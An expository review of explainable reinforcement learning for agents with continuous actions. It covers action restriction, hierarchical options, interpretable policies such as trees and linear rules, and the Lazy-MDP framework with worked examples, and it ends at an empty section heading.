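# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents with continuous actions through fewer choices and hierarchical controllers

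## Why are agents with many continuous actions hard to explain?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. Over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used the method to play Go and Atari games, control robots and fine-tune language models. Most of these agents store what they have learned in neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights why it produced one action rather than another. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to find those reasons.

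Much of the research on explaining reinforcement-learning agents developed around agents that choose from a few discrete actions, such as left, right and fire. Many agents that people would like to use outside games instead set continuous quantities, often several at once. An agent might set the torque at every joint of a robot, the dose of a drug, or the share of a fund that goes into each asset.

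### States, actions and values

Lek (2023), in *Towards Interpretable High-Dimensional Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a savings problem that can illustrate all the basic definitions. An investor starts with $100,000 and wants at least $400,000, adjusted for inflation, forty years later. Once a year the agent divides the money among seven kinds of asset, including shares, bonds, property and cash.

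Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action) and a reward function. In the savings problem, a state is a list of 17 numbers: the latest return on each of the seven assets, the seven current portfolio weights, inflation, wealth and the time left. An action is a list of seven new nonnegative weights that add up to one. The transitions come from the markets. The reward is 1 in the last year if the investor has reached the goal, and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

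A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A deterministic policy gives one action per state, while a stochastic policy gives probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Two functions measure the agent's prospects under a policy:

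$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \;\big|\; \text{action } a \text{ in state } s\,\big]$$

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy π. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The advantage of the action is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The investor's reward is either 0 or 1, so without discounting, V and Q are probabilities of reaching the goal. Suppose the policy gives a 70 percent chance of reaching the goal, and moving everything into cash this year would cut the chance to 62 percent. Then V is 0.70, the Q-value of the move is 0.62, and its advantage is −0.08.

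Algorithms for continuous actions commonly train two networks together, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates Q-values. The algorithm compares each estimate with a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated Q-value at the next step, and adjusts the critic to reduce the difference. The actor is the policy. It maps the state to an action, and training shifts its output towards actions with high estimated Q-values.

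### What goes wrong without a menu

For an agent with four possible moves, computing the four Q-values and pointing to the largest already gives a decent explanation. The investor's agent has too many possible actions to list this way. Even if portfolio weights could move only in steps of ten percentage points, seven assets would allow 8,008 different portfolios, and steps of one point would allow about 1.7 billion. Lek points out that finding the action with the highest Q-value becomes an optimisation problem that may take a great deal of computation or be practically unsolvable, and that averaging Q-values over a policy's possible actions, a simple weighted sum in the discrete case, becomes an integral. The actor avoids the search by learning to output a good action directly, but it doesn't output the next-best actions for comparison, and its choice isn't guaranteed to have the highest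 Q-value. The explanation "It did this because this was best" is therefore only approximately true of the agent.

Several well-known explanation methods depend on the agent having a discrete set of actions. VIPER, which imitates a trained network with a decision tree, works only for policies based on Q-values, according to *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026). SILVER, which builds a readable policy from feature attributions, looks for states on the border between two actions, and a torque that varies smoothly has no such border. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) extended SILVER to more than two actions and to image inputs, but they still tested it on games with discrete moves.

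Actions with many components also take many numbers to explain. A common kind of explanation assigns each input a share of the credit for an output, usually its Shapley value, which is the input's average contribution over all orders in which inputs could be added. With 17 inputs and seven outputs, that makes 119 numbers for one year's decision and 4,760 for a forty-year episode. Decision trees have the same problem, and Lek judged a readable tree with that many inputs and outputs infeasible. This was probably too pessimistic as a general view, because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have since extracted compact rules for continuous actions in nine control tasks. But each of their rules still needs a separate linear formula for every component of the action.

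Some agents control far more than seven components. *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow* (Wei, Zuo and Sui, 2026) describes an agent trained to move a simulated human body with 700 actuators. Even if each actuator could only be on or off, the number of possible actions would have 211 digits. Such bodies are also redundant, since many patterns of muscle activation produce the same torque at a joint. Someone who asks why the agent used one pattern rather than another may find no reason in the movement, because both would have produced it. The patterns may differ only in internal forces and effort.

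Time adds a difficulty of its own, and medicine offers a good illustration. A counterfactual explanation describes a different course of action that would have turned out better. For discrete actions, one earlier method searched for a better sequence that differed from the real one in at most k actions. That count is useless when actions are real numbers, because almost any alternative differs a little at every step. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a distance between whole sequences:

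$$D = \sum_i \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

Here a_i is the action taken at step i, a'_i is the alternative, and δ is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite. The motivating example is an agent that sets an insulin dose about every three minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. Over one hour, the actual doses earned a reward of 12.8, and the best of three alternatives earned 13.7 at a distance of 1.13. There are about twenty doses in an hour, so each dose changed by roughly 6 percent on average. A doctor who wants to know which dose was the mistake may well get no useful answer, because the improvement can come from many small adjustments that only make sense together.

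The savings agents' plans were also hard to see, but for a simpler reason. On average across many simulated futures, Lek's unrestricted agents moved sensibly from risky assets to safer ones, but within a single future they changed their allocations sharply from year to year and often put nearly everything into one asset.

### What counts as an explanation, and of what

Qian and colleagues distinguish interpretable agents from post-hoc explanations, as does most of the field, although the terms vary. A person can follow an interpretable agent's decision process directly, perhaps because the policy is a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained agent, which may itself remain opaque. Lek compares an interpretable agent to a chef in a glass kitchen, where a visitor can watch every ingredient go in, and a post-hoc explanation to a chef who cooks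 behind a closed door and describes the recipe afterwards. The second chef's description may be honest, but the visitor cannot check whether it matches what the chef did.

Surrogate models are hard to classify as either interpretable policies or post-hoc explanations. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a tree, fitted to the recorded behaviour of a complicated agent. Qian and colleagues count the result as an interpretable policy, whereas Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe their own rules as post-hoc. The classification depends on which model chooses the actions. If the network still chooses them, the tree is an explanation of the network, and it is only as good as its fidelity, which is how closely the tree's actions match the network's. If the tree chooses them, a person who reads the tree is reading the agent's policy itself, and the question is whether the tree performs the task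 as well as the network did.

Explanations also differ in what they explain, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers on this basis. For the investor, explaining a single action could mean saying why the agent moved a fifth of the fund from shares to bonds this year. Explaining a sequence of actions could mean saying why one run of forty years ended short of the goal, and explaining the whole policy would mean describing what the agent tends to do as wealth grows and time runs out. Saulières counted 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences. He suspects that the imbalance comes from research on classifiers, where there is only a single decision or a whole model to explain. The shortage of work on sequences is unfortunate for continuous control, because a plan made of many small adjustments is visible in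 the sequence but hardly at all in any one step.

### Controllers that work in longer steps

One way to make a plan visible is to build it into the agent. In a hierarchical controller, a high-level part chooses among low-level parts, and the low-level parts produce the actual torques, doses or weights. The standard formal unit for this is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced as a way of extending the idea of an action over a period of time. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

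- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π is the policy that acts while the option runs.
- β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

An option for opening a door might be available in any state with a closed door within reach. Its policy would have the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option would end once the door was open. An ordinary action is also an option, one that always ends after one step. In the more general version of the definition, stopping may depend on the history since the option began, so an option can run for a fixed number of steps.

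The high-level part can learn values for options much as an ordinary agent learns values for actions. If option o starts in state s and runs for k steps, its value is

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})\big]$$

where k may itself be random. Because the steps now differ in length, the resulting problem is a semi-Markov decision process.

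Hierarchical control can make an agent easier to explain because it reduces several hundred joint commands to "walk to the door, open it, go through", and each phrase corresponds to a part of the agent. The gain is only partial, because the policy inside an option can be as opaque as any other network, and an option discovered by training may not match anything people have a word for. Researchers originally developed hierarchical methods to improve performance and generalisation, and 12 of the 20 hierarchical works that Saulières lists have interpretability as an aim.

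### Simplicity and structure

Lek's thesis proposes that two principles, simplicity and structure, together make it feasible to explain agents with many continuous actions. Simplicity means restricting the agent to fewer but meaningful actions. Structure means organising the agent into understandable parts, so that its decisions come with an explicit statement of when to act and a number for how much acting is worth. Lek claims that an agent built this way can be explained without a significant loss of performance.

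The source is Lek's master's thesis in quantitative finance, submitted to the Erasmus School of Economics in Rotterdam in November 2023. Staff of Ortec Finance, a financial software and advisory company, helped supervise it, but according to the title page, Lek alone is responsible for the content. Lek tested the idea only on the savings problem, with simulated economic futures from a single generator, and lists both facts as limitations. The thesis is best read as a clearly stated hypothesis with one worked example.

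The two principles, simplicity and structure, serve different purposes, and neither is enough alone. An agent that picks one portfolio and holds it for forty years is as simple as possible, but it cannot respond to a crash or to early success, and Lek's version did much worse than the flexible agents. A controller that switches among clearly labelled parts every few moments has structure, but an explanation of its behaviour would be about as long as before. Lek's design adds a small top-level controller that decides only whether to keep the current portfolio or change it. The difference between its two Q-values is a single number, so attributing it to the inputs takes 17 entries, one per input, compared with 119 for the full action.

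This saving is limited because the small controller makes only the decision to change, while a separate actor, still a neural network, picks the seven new weights. Someone may get a short and faithful answer about why the fund moved now, but explaining why it moved into property is nearly as hard as before. This matters less to a pension board that sets its own portfolio and wants a warning when to reconsider it, because the board mainly needs an explanation of the timing.

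The restriction may also remove what made the agent useful. Wei and colleagues argue that, for bodies with many muscles, methods that confine control to a few dimensions make learning easier but give up the flexibility that the extra muscles provide. Their concern is performance, not explanation, but it bears directly on Lek's claim that little is lost.

Saulières's survey classifies the parts of Lek's proposal separately. It lists hierarchical policies as interpretable policies. Lazy-MDPs, the framework by Jacq and colleagues that Lek builds on, fall under human-readable decision processes because they change the task by penalizing the agent whenever it departs from a default policy. Shapley-based methods appear mostly under feature importance, as explanations of single actions. Lek's thesis, which is not in the survey's tables, contributes the combination of these parts. The redesigned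 task and hierarchical controller leave less for a post-hoc method to explain.

Although his title uses the word "interpretable", Lek argues that fully interpretable or explainable agents exist only in highly simplified settings. He says users of complex agents should instead look for what he calls a rational agent, whose behaviour is coherent and makes sense to a person even if its inner workings do not. He would use such agents as advisers, with a human making the final decision. This standard is weaker than interpretability, and relying on it alone is risky, because behaviour can look sensible for reasons unrelated to how the agent produced it.

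## Does a smaller set of actions have to cost performance?

Lek claims that a designer can restrict an agent to fewer actions without losing much performance. A short argument shows that restriction can never raise the best achievable performance. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, let Π be the set of policies open to the unrestricted agent, and let Π_R be the subset that remains after the restriction. Then

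$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_R} J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi)$$

because the best restricted policy also belongs to the full set. The inequality holds for any task and any restriction, whether the designer removes actions, hides inputs or insists on a simple rule. It leaves the size of the loss open, though, and the loss is zero if one of the best policies survives.

*Local Connection Reinforcement Learning Method for Efficient Control of Robotic Peg-in-Hole Assembly* (Gai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which simplifying the controller may or may not reduce performance, depending on which weights the designer removes. The system has three state variables and three actions, and each action is a weighted sum of the state variables, for nine weights in total. Keeping only the four weights that link an action to variables it affects does not reduce performance, because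 the designer can still choose how quickly each part of the system settles. If the designer also removes some of those four, two of the three numbers that govern the settling are always equal and opposite, so the designer can no longer set them freely.

### What training changes

The inequality compares the best policies in each set, and training rarely finds those. Write π* for the best policy of all, π*_R for the best restricted policy, and π̂_R for the restricted policy that training actually produces. The restricted agent's loss then splits into two parts:

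$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_R) = \underbrace{\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_R)\big]}_{\text{price of the restriction}} + \underbrace{\big[J(\pi^*_R) - J(\hat\pi_R)\big]}_{\text{training shortfall}}$$

Restricting an agent's actions can lower the best return it could reach, but an unrestricted agent may end training further below its own best return, because it has more to explore and more ways to get stuck. Suppose the best possible return is 100 without the restriction and 95 with it. If training brings the unrestricted agent to 85 and the restricted agent to 92, the restricted agent's return is 7 higher.

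### Controllers limited to extremes

In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) tested agents that could send each motor only its maximum or minimum command, which engineers call bang-bang control. A standard continuous policy outputs a normal distribution for each action component and samples from it. They replaced that distribution with a weighted coin flip between the two extremes and left the rest of the training algorithm nearly unchanged. They tested this change in four algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2) on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, with four training runs each. On most tasks, the bang-bang agents performed about as well as the ordinary ones.

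Optimal control theory explains much of this. Suppose that the action a, between −1 and 1, changes the state at a rate proportional to a, and that effort costs c(a). Let k be the value of pushing the state in the direction that a positive action pushes it. At each instant the best action maximises

$$k\,a - c(a), \qquad -1 \le a \le 1$$

With no penalty for effort, this is a straight line in a, so the best action is +1 if k is positive and −1 if k is negative. With a penalty of |a|, the best action is zero when k is between −1 and 1, and +1 or −1 otherwise. With a penalty of a², the best action is k/2, capped at ±1, and an agent limited to the extremes cannot take the values in between. The derivation assumes continuous time, but these agents act 40 to 100 times a second, which the researchers judged close enough.

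Many of the benchmark tasks don't penalize effort, and on those the ordinary agents learned to use mostly extreme actions, so the restriction removed actions they hardly used. On a task that does penalize effort, swinging up a pole on a cart and balancing it, the ordinary agent used extreme commands for the swing and near-zero commands for the balancing. The bang-bang agent also got the pole up, but it kept incurring the full effort penalty at every step. The result therefore depends as much on the reward functions as on the agents, and it may not carry over to real robots, where abrupt switching wears out the hardware.

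Seyde and colleagues also tried to separate the two parts of the loss. They trained an ordinary student and a bang-bang student to copy a trained ordinary agent, so neither student had to discover the behaviour itself. The bang-bang student did well on every task except the humanoid, which suggests that the restriction itself did little harm on the other tasks. The restriction helped exploration when rewards were rare and effort was penalised. In those tasks, the ordinary agents learned to save effort by doing almost nothing, and their returns fell to zero. The bang-bang agents could not save effort, so they kept moving, found the rewards and solved the tasks, even though the best policy was outside the set available to them.

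### A short list of values for each joint

A less severe restriction gives each joint a short list of allowed values. The difficulty is the number of combinations. A simulated humanoid with 17 joints and 33 values per joint has about 6.5 × 10²⁵ possible actions, far too many for a network with one output per action. Tavakoli, Pardo and Kormushev (2017), in *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the network one branch per joint instead, which needs only 17 × 33 = 561 outputs. A shared part of the network reads the state, and each branch d then scores its own joint's values:

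$$Q_d(s,a_d) = V(s) + \Big(A_d(s,a_d) - \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{a'_d} A_d(s,a'_d)\Big)$$

Here n is the number of values on the list. The agent picks the highest-scoring value for each joint and combines these into the full action. Over six runs, it clearly beat DDPG, a leading continuous-action algorithm of the time, on the humanoid, but equalled or trailed DDPG on simpler bodies. A version with a separate network for each joint got rapidly worse as the number of joints grew, so coordinating the joints apparently requires the shared part of the network.

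Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, cut each joint's options to three values (full forward, zero, full reverse) and defined the value of a whole action as the average of the joints' separate scores. This average is highest when each joint's score is highest, so the agent can choose each joint's value separately. Their agent, DecQN, was competitive with two strong continuous-action algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, on bodies with up to 38 action components, over ten runs. It lost some performance when controlling a humanoid from camera images.

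DecQN helps explanation by giving the agent something like the short list of options that a simple game agent has, with 38 × 3 = 114 scores in place of infinitely many actions. But because DecQN averages these scores, it cannot express that two joint movements are good together and bad apart. In a small two-player game, it learned accurate values around the best policy even though it could not represent the full set of values. That is enough for choosing actions, but explaining why the agent rejected an alternative requires the alternative's value, which may be wrong.

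Later work still uses this approach. *Growing Q-Networks* (2024) adapts the resolution of the lists during training, partly because very fine lists can make coordination harder. The traffic-signal agent in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) also uses the branching design, with 49 options in each local branch and 41 in a global one.

### Few actions can still be meaningless

A bang-bang walker with six joints has only 2⁶ = 64 possible actions, but in an episode of 1,000 steps it makes 6,000 choices between forward and reverse. A person couldn't follow these choices as a plan, because each command lasts a few hundredths of a second and its effect depends on what the other joints are doing and on the commands before and after it. Penalizing effort and sudden changes makes the movement smoother, but Seyde and colleagues found that it could also lower the score on the original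 task, as it did for a four-legged robot.

In *Learning body-affordances to simplify action spaces*, Guttenberg, Biehl and Kanai (2017) simplified actions by their outcomes, controlling a simulated eight-joint arm with two numbers. One network turns the two numbers and a depth-camera image into a joint command, and a second predicts where the arm will end up. They laid a 9-by-9 grid over the two numbers and trained the first network to spread the 81 resulting positions of the arm's tip as far apart as possible, while keeping the positions for neighbouring grid points close together. The two numbers therefore work roughly like map coordinates for the tip. For a six-legged robot, two numbers replaced a plan of 180 settings (36 at each of five moments) and selected where the robot would walk.

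This interface still allows infinitely many actions, but it is far easier to explain than the walker's 64 because each action lasts long enough to produce an outcome that a person can name. Lek's phrase "fewer but meaningful" therefore combines two separate requirements, and most of the evidence on performance concerns only "fewer". Guttenberg and colleagues did not test whether an agent learns tasks faster or scores higher through the two numbers, so the restriction's effect on performance is unknown.

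### Linear rules and fixed rhythms

A designer can also keep the full set of actions and simplify the rule that produces them. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) tested linear policies, in which each motor torque is a weighted sum of the observations, on six standard simulated bodies. Averaged over three runs, the linear policy scored 6,440 on the humanoid, against a published 6,482 for a neural network, and 4,607 against 5,007 on the ant, a four-legged body. On the swimmer, it beat the network by 366 to 131. A slightly richer policy, which first passes the observations through random sine waves, beat the network on five of the six tasks.

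The researchers took this partly as a criticism of the tasks. The bodies always started in nearly the same position, so a policy only had to work along one narrow path. When the researchers sometimes started a two-legged walker lying on the ground, the linear policy learned to get up but walked less efficiently than the neural network. A policy with 500 sine-wave features scored best, so extra capacity helped on the harder task, but a deep network wasn't necessary. Linear policies can also be hard to read. The humanoid's policy has 6,392 weights because it maps 376 inputs to 17 torques.

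Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the observations from the policy altogether. Each joint i follows a fixed rhythm:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin\big(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\big) + b_i$$

Here q_i is the desired joint angle, a_i the size of the swing, φ_i its timing relative to the other joints and b_i its centre. The phase θ_i advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another otherwise. A standard low-level controller turns the desired angles into torques. An optimiser tunes these few numbers using only the total return of each episode. The table gives mean scores over ten runs for this method, for SAC, a strong deep-learning algorithm, and for ARS, a simple method for training linear policies. SAC and ARS each trained for one million steps.

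| Body | SAC | Linear policy (ARS) | Fixed rhythm | Fixed rhythm, triple training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,538 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

At the normal budget, the fixed rhythm scored between 23 and 47 percent of SAC's score on four bodies and beat SAC on the swimmer. It used about 27,000 times fewer parameters on average. Raffin and colleagues also ran both policies on a real, cat-sized four-legged robot. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot because its commands were too jerky, while the fixed rhythm's speed fell only from 0.55 to 0.36. They deliberately left out the usual techniques for preparing a simulated policy for hardware, so the comparison is unfavourable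 to SAC. The fixed rhythm, however, cannot react to a push or recover from a fall.

The linear policies look much weaker here than in 2017. Training time probably explains part of the difference. On the hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues' linear policy needed 13,920 episodes to reach 90 percent of its final score, while a million steps is only about 1,000 full-length episodes. Competing methods have also improved. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) describes a method that adds tree search to PPO, which beats plain PPO by 11.2 percent on the hopper and 28.6 percent on the half-cheetah. A simple policy that matched the best networks in 2017, or PPO in 2023, may not match the best methods now.

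### Is the trade-off overstated?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that people overstate the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She says simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones on well-prepared structured data with meaningful features. If many models fit the data almost equally well, a simple one is probably among them. She also argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

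Rudin's argument about many good models has a natural counterpart in control. A body with redundant muscles can produce the same movement in many ways, so there may well be a simple policy among the good ones. But she was writing about prediction, where a mistake on one case does not change the next, whereas a controller's small error changes the states it reaches afterwards.

In *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) explicitly applied Rudin's position to control. They trained decision trees to copy neural-network agents. A tree trained only on the network's own runs can easily fail, because a network that balances a pole well almost never lets it tip far, so the tree sees almost no examples of how to recover. Their method let the current tree act, recorded what the network would have done in the states the tree reached,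 and retrained the tree on the enlarged data. The resulting trees solved all seven small control tasks and often outscored the networks. One tree landed a simulated spacecraft using 31 parameters, compared with the network's 9,797.

This supports Rudin, with some reservations. Only two of the seven tasks had continuous actions, and in both the action was a single number. Each tree was the best of up to 110 candidates, which gives it an advantage over a single teacher. The trees compare weighted sums of the inputs with a threshold, so a rule may add a position, a speed and an angle into a number with no physical meaning. The researchers call such rules difficult to interpret.

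Ordinary trees that test one input at a time are easier to read, but their performance falls behind a neural network's sooner. If each leaf holds one fixed action, a tree with 12 leaves is also an agent with only 12 actions. Cichocki (2025) found in a bachelor's thesis, *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, that 12 leaves were enough to match the network on a pole-balancing task and on the swimmer. On the hopper, which has 11 inputs and three torques, trees with fewer than 50 leaves scored below 1,000, and even trees with 1,000 leaves scored only about 3,000, against 3,766 for the network. Two pole-balancing trees with almost the same structure scored 10,000 and 597, so a person who approved the good tree after reading it might have approved the bad one too.

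Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a much larger experiment. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, they trained about 40,000 linear rules, trees and small networks to imitate expert agents. The copies almost always matched the experts on classic control tasks, but on average they performed worse than the experts on robot bodies simulated with the MuJoCo physics engine. No type of policy gave the best balance of performance and readability on every task.

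Imitation itself may cause part of the loss. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that a small tree copying a complicated policy may use its few branches on details that do not matter for the return. Training the tree directly on reward avoids this. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), directly trained trees averaged −502 on a pendulum task, compared with −1,137 for a competing tree method. That is a large improvement but well short of the −170 that Engelhardt and colleagues required to count the pendulum as solved. Another remedy is to put a linear formula in each leaf. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) reports that this made continuous tasks easier for trees than discrete ones, though it tested bodies with at most four action components.

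Rudin's claim seems right for control tasks with a few inputs and one or two action components. In walking and hopping tasks, single rules and small trees usually lose some performance, and the best-known exceptions are tasks that one repeated motion can solve. Designs that combine several linear rules, or let a tree choose among learned skills, are meant to reduce that loss. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) describes a tool that lets a designer set the largest acceptable loss, ε, and then searches for a small tree within that bound.

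### Measuring the loss

Raw scores are hard to compare, because 500 points may be most of the available improvement on one task and very little on another. A more useful number is the share of the gap recovered:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{restricted score} - \text{simple baseline}}{\text{unrestricted score} - \text{simple baseline}}$$

A share of 1 means that the restricted agent did as well as the unrestricted one, and 0 means that it did no better than the simple baseline. Kohler and colleagues used the same kind of scale, with a random agent at the bottom and the expert at the top. But a random agent is easy to beat, so using it as the baseline makes restricted agents look good. A better baseline is something people might actually use, such as a fixed rhythm for a robot or an unchanging portfolio for an investor.

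On the hopper in the table above, with the fixed rhythm as the baseline, the linear policy's share is (2,538 − 1,241) / (4,039 − 1,241), or 46 percent. With a baseline of zero, it would be 63 percent. The measure is unreliable when the unrestricted agent scores close to the baseline or below it. DDPG scored 1,240 on the hopper, so using it as the unrestricted agent makes the denominator −1. On the swimmer, the linear policy's share relative to SAC is 77 percent, even though both agents scored below the fixed rhythm. Anyone using the measure should therefore report the three scores along with the share.

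The share also means little unless both agents get the same tuning effort and training budget. The bang-bang experiments come close to this because they changed little besides the output distribution, but they mostly used default settings that others had chosen for ordinary policies. Raffin and colleagues took SAC's settings mostly from earlier papers but chose the search ranges for their rhythms separately for each body. Tripling the rhythms' training budget raised the ant's score by 72 percent.

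Comparisons need several training runs because chance strongly affects the results. SAC's average score on the ant task has a standard error of 352 even over ten runs, and many of the older results come from three or four. If researchers pick the best of many candidates, they should do so for both methods being compared, then test the winners on new episodes.

A tree also needs to be compared with a neural network of similar size. If a tree with a few dozen parameters performs as well as a network with hundreds of thousands, the task may be easy, and a tiny network might have done just as well. In Kohler and colleagues' experiment, the small networks tended to score higher than the trees and linear rules on the classic control tasks.

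## How does an agent learn when to act, and what does that show?

An agent can also make fewer choices by acting only some of the time. If an investor changes a portfolio in only three of forty years, there are three decisions to explain instead of forty, and their timing may itself be informative. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea. The agent normally leaves control to a default policy and is penalized whenever it takes over, so it has to learn when to act as well as how.

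### The lazy action and the lazy gap

The method starts from any Markov decision process with discrete actions. The designer picks a default policy, written π̄, which can be a hand-written controller, a program, an earlier agent or simply random choice. The designer also sets a control penalty, η. The agent's list of actions then gains one entry, the lazy action ā. When the agent picks ā, the default policy chooses the actual action. Every other action works as before but costs η:

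$$r_+(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) - \eta & \text{if } a \text{ is an ordinary action} \\ \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \bar\pi}\,[r(s,a')] & \text{if } a = \bar a \end{cases}$$

The modified task is still a Markov decision process, so standard algorithms can train the agent without any change. The agent's value in this task splits into two parts:

$$V_+(s) = V(s) - \eta\, N(s)$$

Here V(s) is the expected task return from the agent's actions and the default's combined. N(s) is the expected number of times the agent will take control, with later interventions discounted by γ like later rewards. An agent that takes control at every step forever has N = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99.

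To decide whether to take control, the agent compares its best action with what the default would do. Jacq and colleagues call the difference the lazy gap:

$$G(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\pi}\,[Q(s,a)]$$

The Q-values here are those of ordinary actions in the modified task, so they include the present penalty and all expected future ones. Taking control is worth max Q(s,a). Deferring is worth the average of Q(s,a) over the default's actions, plus η, because each of those Q-values already has the penalty subtracted and a deferring agent doesn't pay it. Taking control is therefore better exactly when G(s) is greater than η. Jacq and colleagues proved that an agent that keeps updating its Q-values under this rule converges to the optimal lazy policy. (One corollary in the longer version of their paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

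### A three-state example

Suppose an episode passes through three states in order, and the agent can go left or right in each. The choice doesn't affect which state comes next, and there is no discounting. Going left always earns 0. Going right earns 0 in state 1, 1 in state 2, and 0.1 in state 3. The default chooses at random.

In state 2, the best action earns 1 and the default earns 0.5 on average, so the lazy gap is 0.5. The gap is 0.05 in state 3 and zero in state 1. The table shows the best lazy policy for three penalties.

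| Penalty η | Takes control in | Expected task return | Penalties paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | States 2 and 3 | 1.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | State 2 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | No state | 0.55 | 0 |

With η at 0.1, the agent loses 0.05 of task return, but a person has only one decision to examine. Raising η to 0.6 makes the agent identical to the random default.

Useful penalties therefore lie in a limited range, and Jacq and colleagues derived both ends. The upper limit is the largest lazy gap under the default's own Q-values in the original task:

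$$\eta_{\max} = \max_s \Big( \max_a Q^{\bar\pi}(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\pi}\,[Q^{\bar\pi}(s,a)] \Big)$$

An agent that never takes control pays no penalties, so its values are simply the default's. If no single departure from the default is worth η, then no combination of departures is worth its total price either. Below the lower limit, the agent takes control everywhere:

$$\eta_{\min} = \min_s \max_a \frac{Q^*(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}[Q^*(s,\cdot)]}{1 + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[Z(s,\cdot)] - \mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}[Z(s,\cdot)]}$$

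Q* is the action-value function of the best policy π* in the original task, and Z is the expected discounted number of steps until the episode ends if the agent follows π* after the next action. The numerator is what the agent gains by acting in state s. The denominator counts the extra penalties, which are one now plus any difference in how long the episode then lasts, because this agent is penalized at every remaining step. In the three-state chain, the limits are 0 and 0.5. The lower limit is zero whenever the default acts optimally in at least one state.

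A designer can estimate the upper limit by evaluating the default policy. The lower limit is harder to estimate because it requires the Q-values of an optimal policy, and finding those roughly amounts to solving the task. In two small grid worlds, with two different defaults in each, Jacq and colleagues found that the share of lazy actions changed at the penalties their formulas predicted.

### How much return can a lazy agent lose?

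A bound on the loss follows from the definition, although the paper doesn't state it. Let J(π) be a policy's expected task return from the start of an episode, and N(π) its expected discounted number of interventions. The optimal lazy policy π_η maximises J − ηN, so on that measure it does at least as well as the best unrestricted policy π*:

$$J(\pi_\eta) - \eta N(\pi_\eta) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - \eta N(\pi^*)$$

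Rearranging gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\eta) \;\le\; \eta\,\big[N(\pi^*) - N(\pi_\eta)\big]$$

The lazy agent therefore loses at most η for every intervention it avoids. In the three-state chain with η at 0.1, the best unrestricted policy intervenes twice and the lazy one once, so the bound is 0.1 and the actual loss is 0.05. With γ at 0.99, no policy can have more than 100 discounted interventions, so a penalty of 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 1 on any task, which may be small or large depending on the rewards.

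Applying the same argument to two different penalties shows that raising η can never increase an optimal lazy agent's expected interventions or its task return. As with agents restricted to fewer actions, a lazy agent can outscore a well-designed ordinary one only because of effects during training. The guarantee also requires an exactly optimal lazy agent, which a trained neural network only approximates.

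### What the lazy agents did

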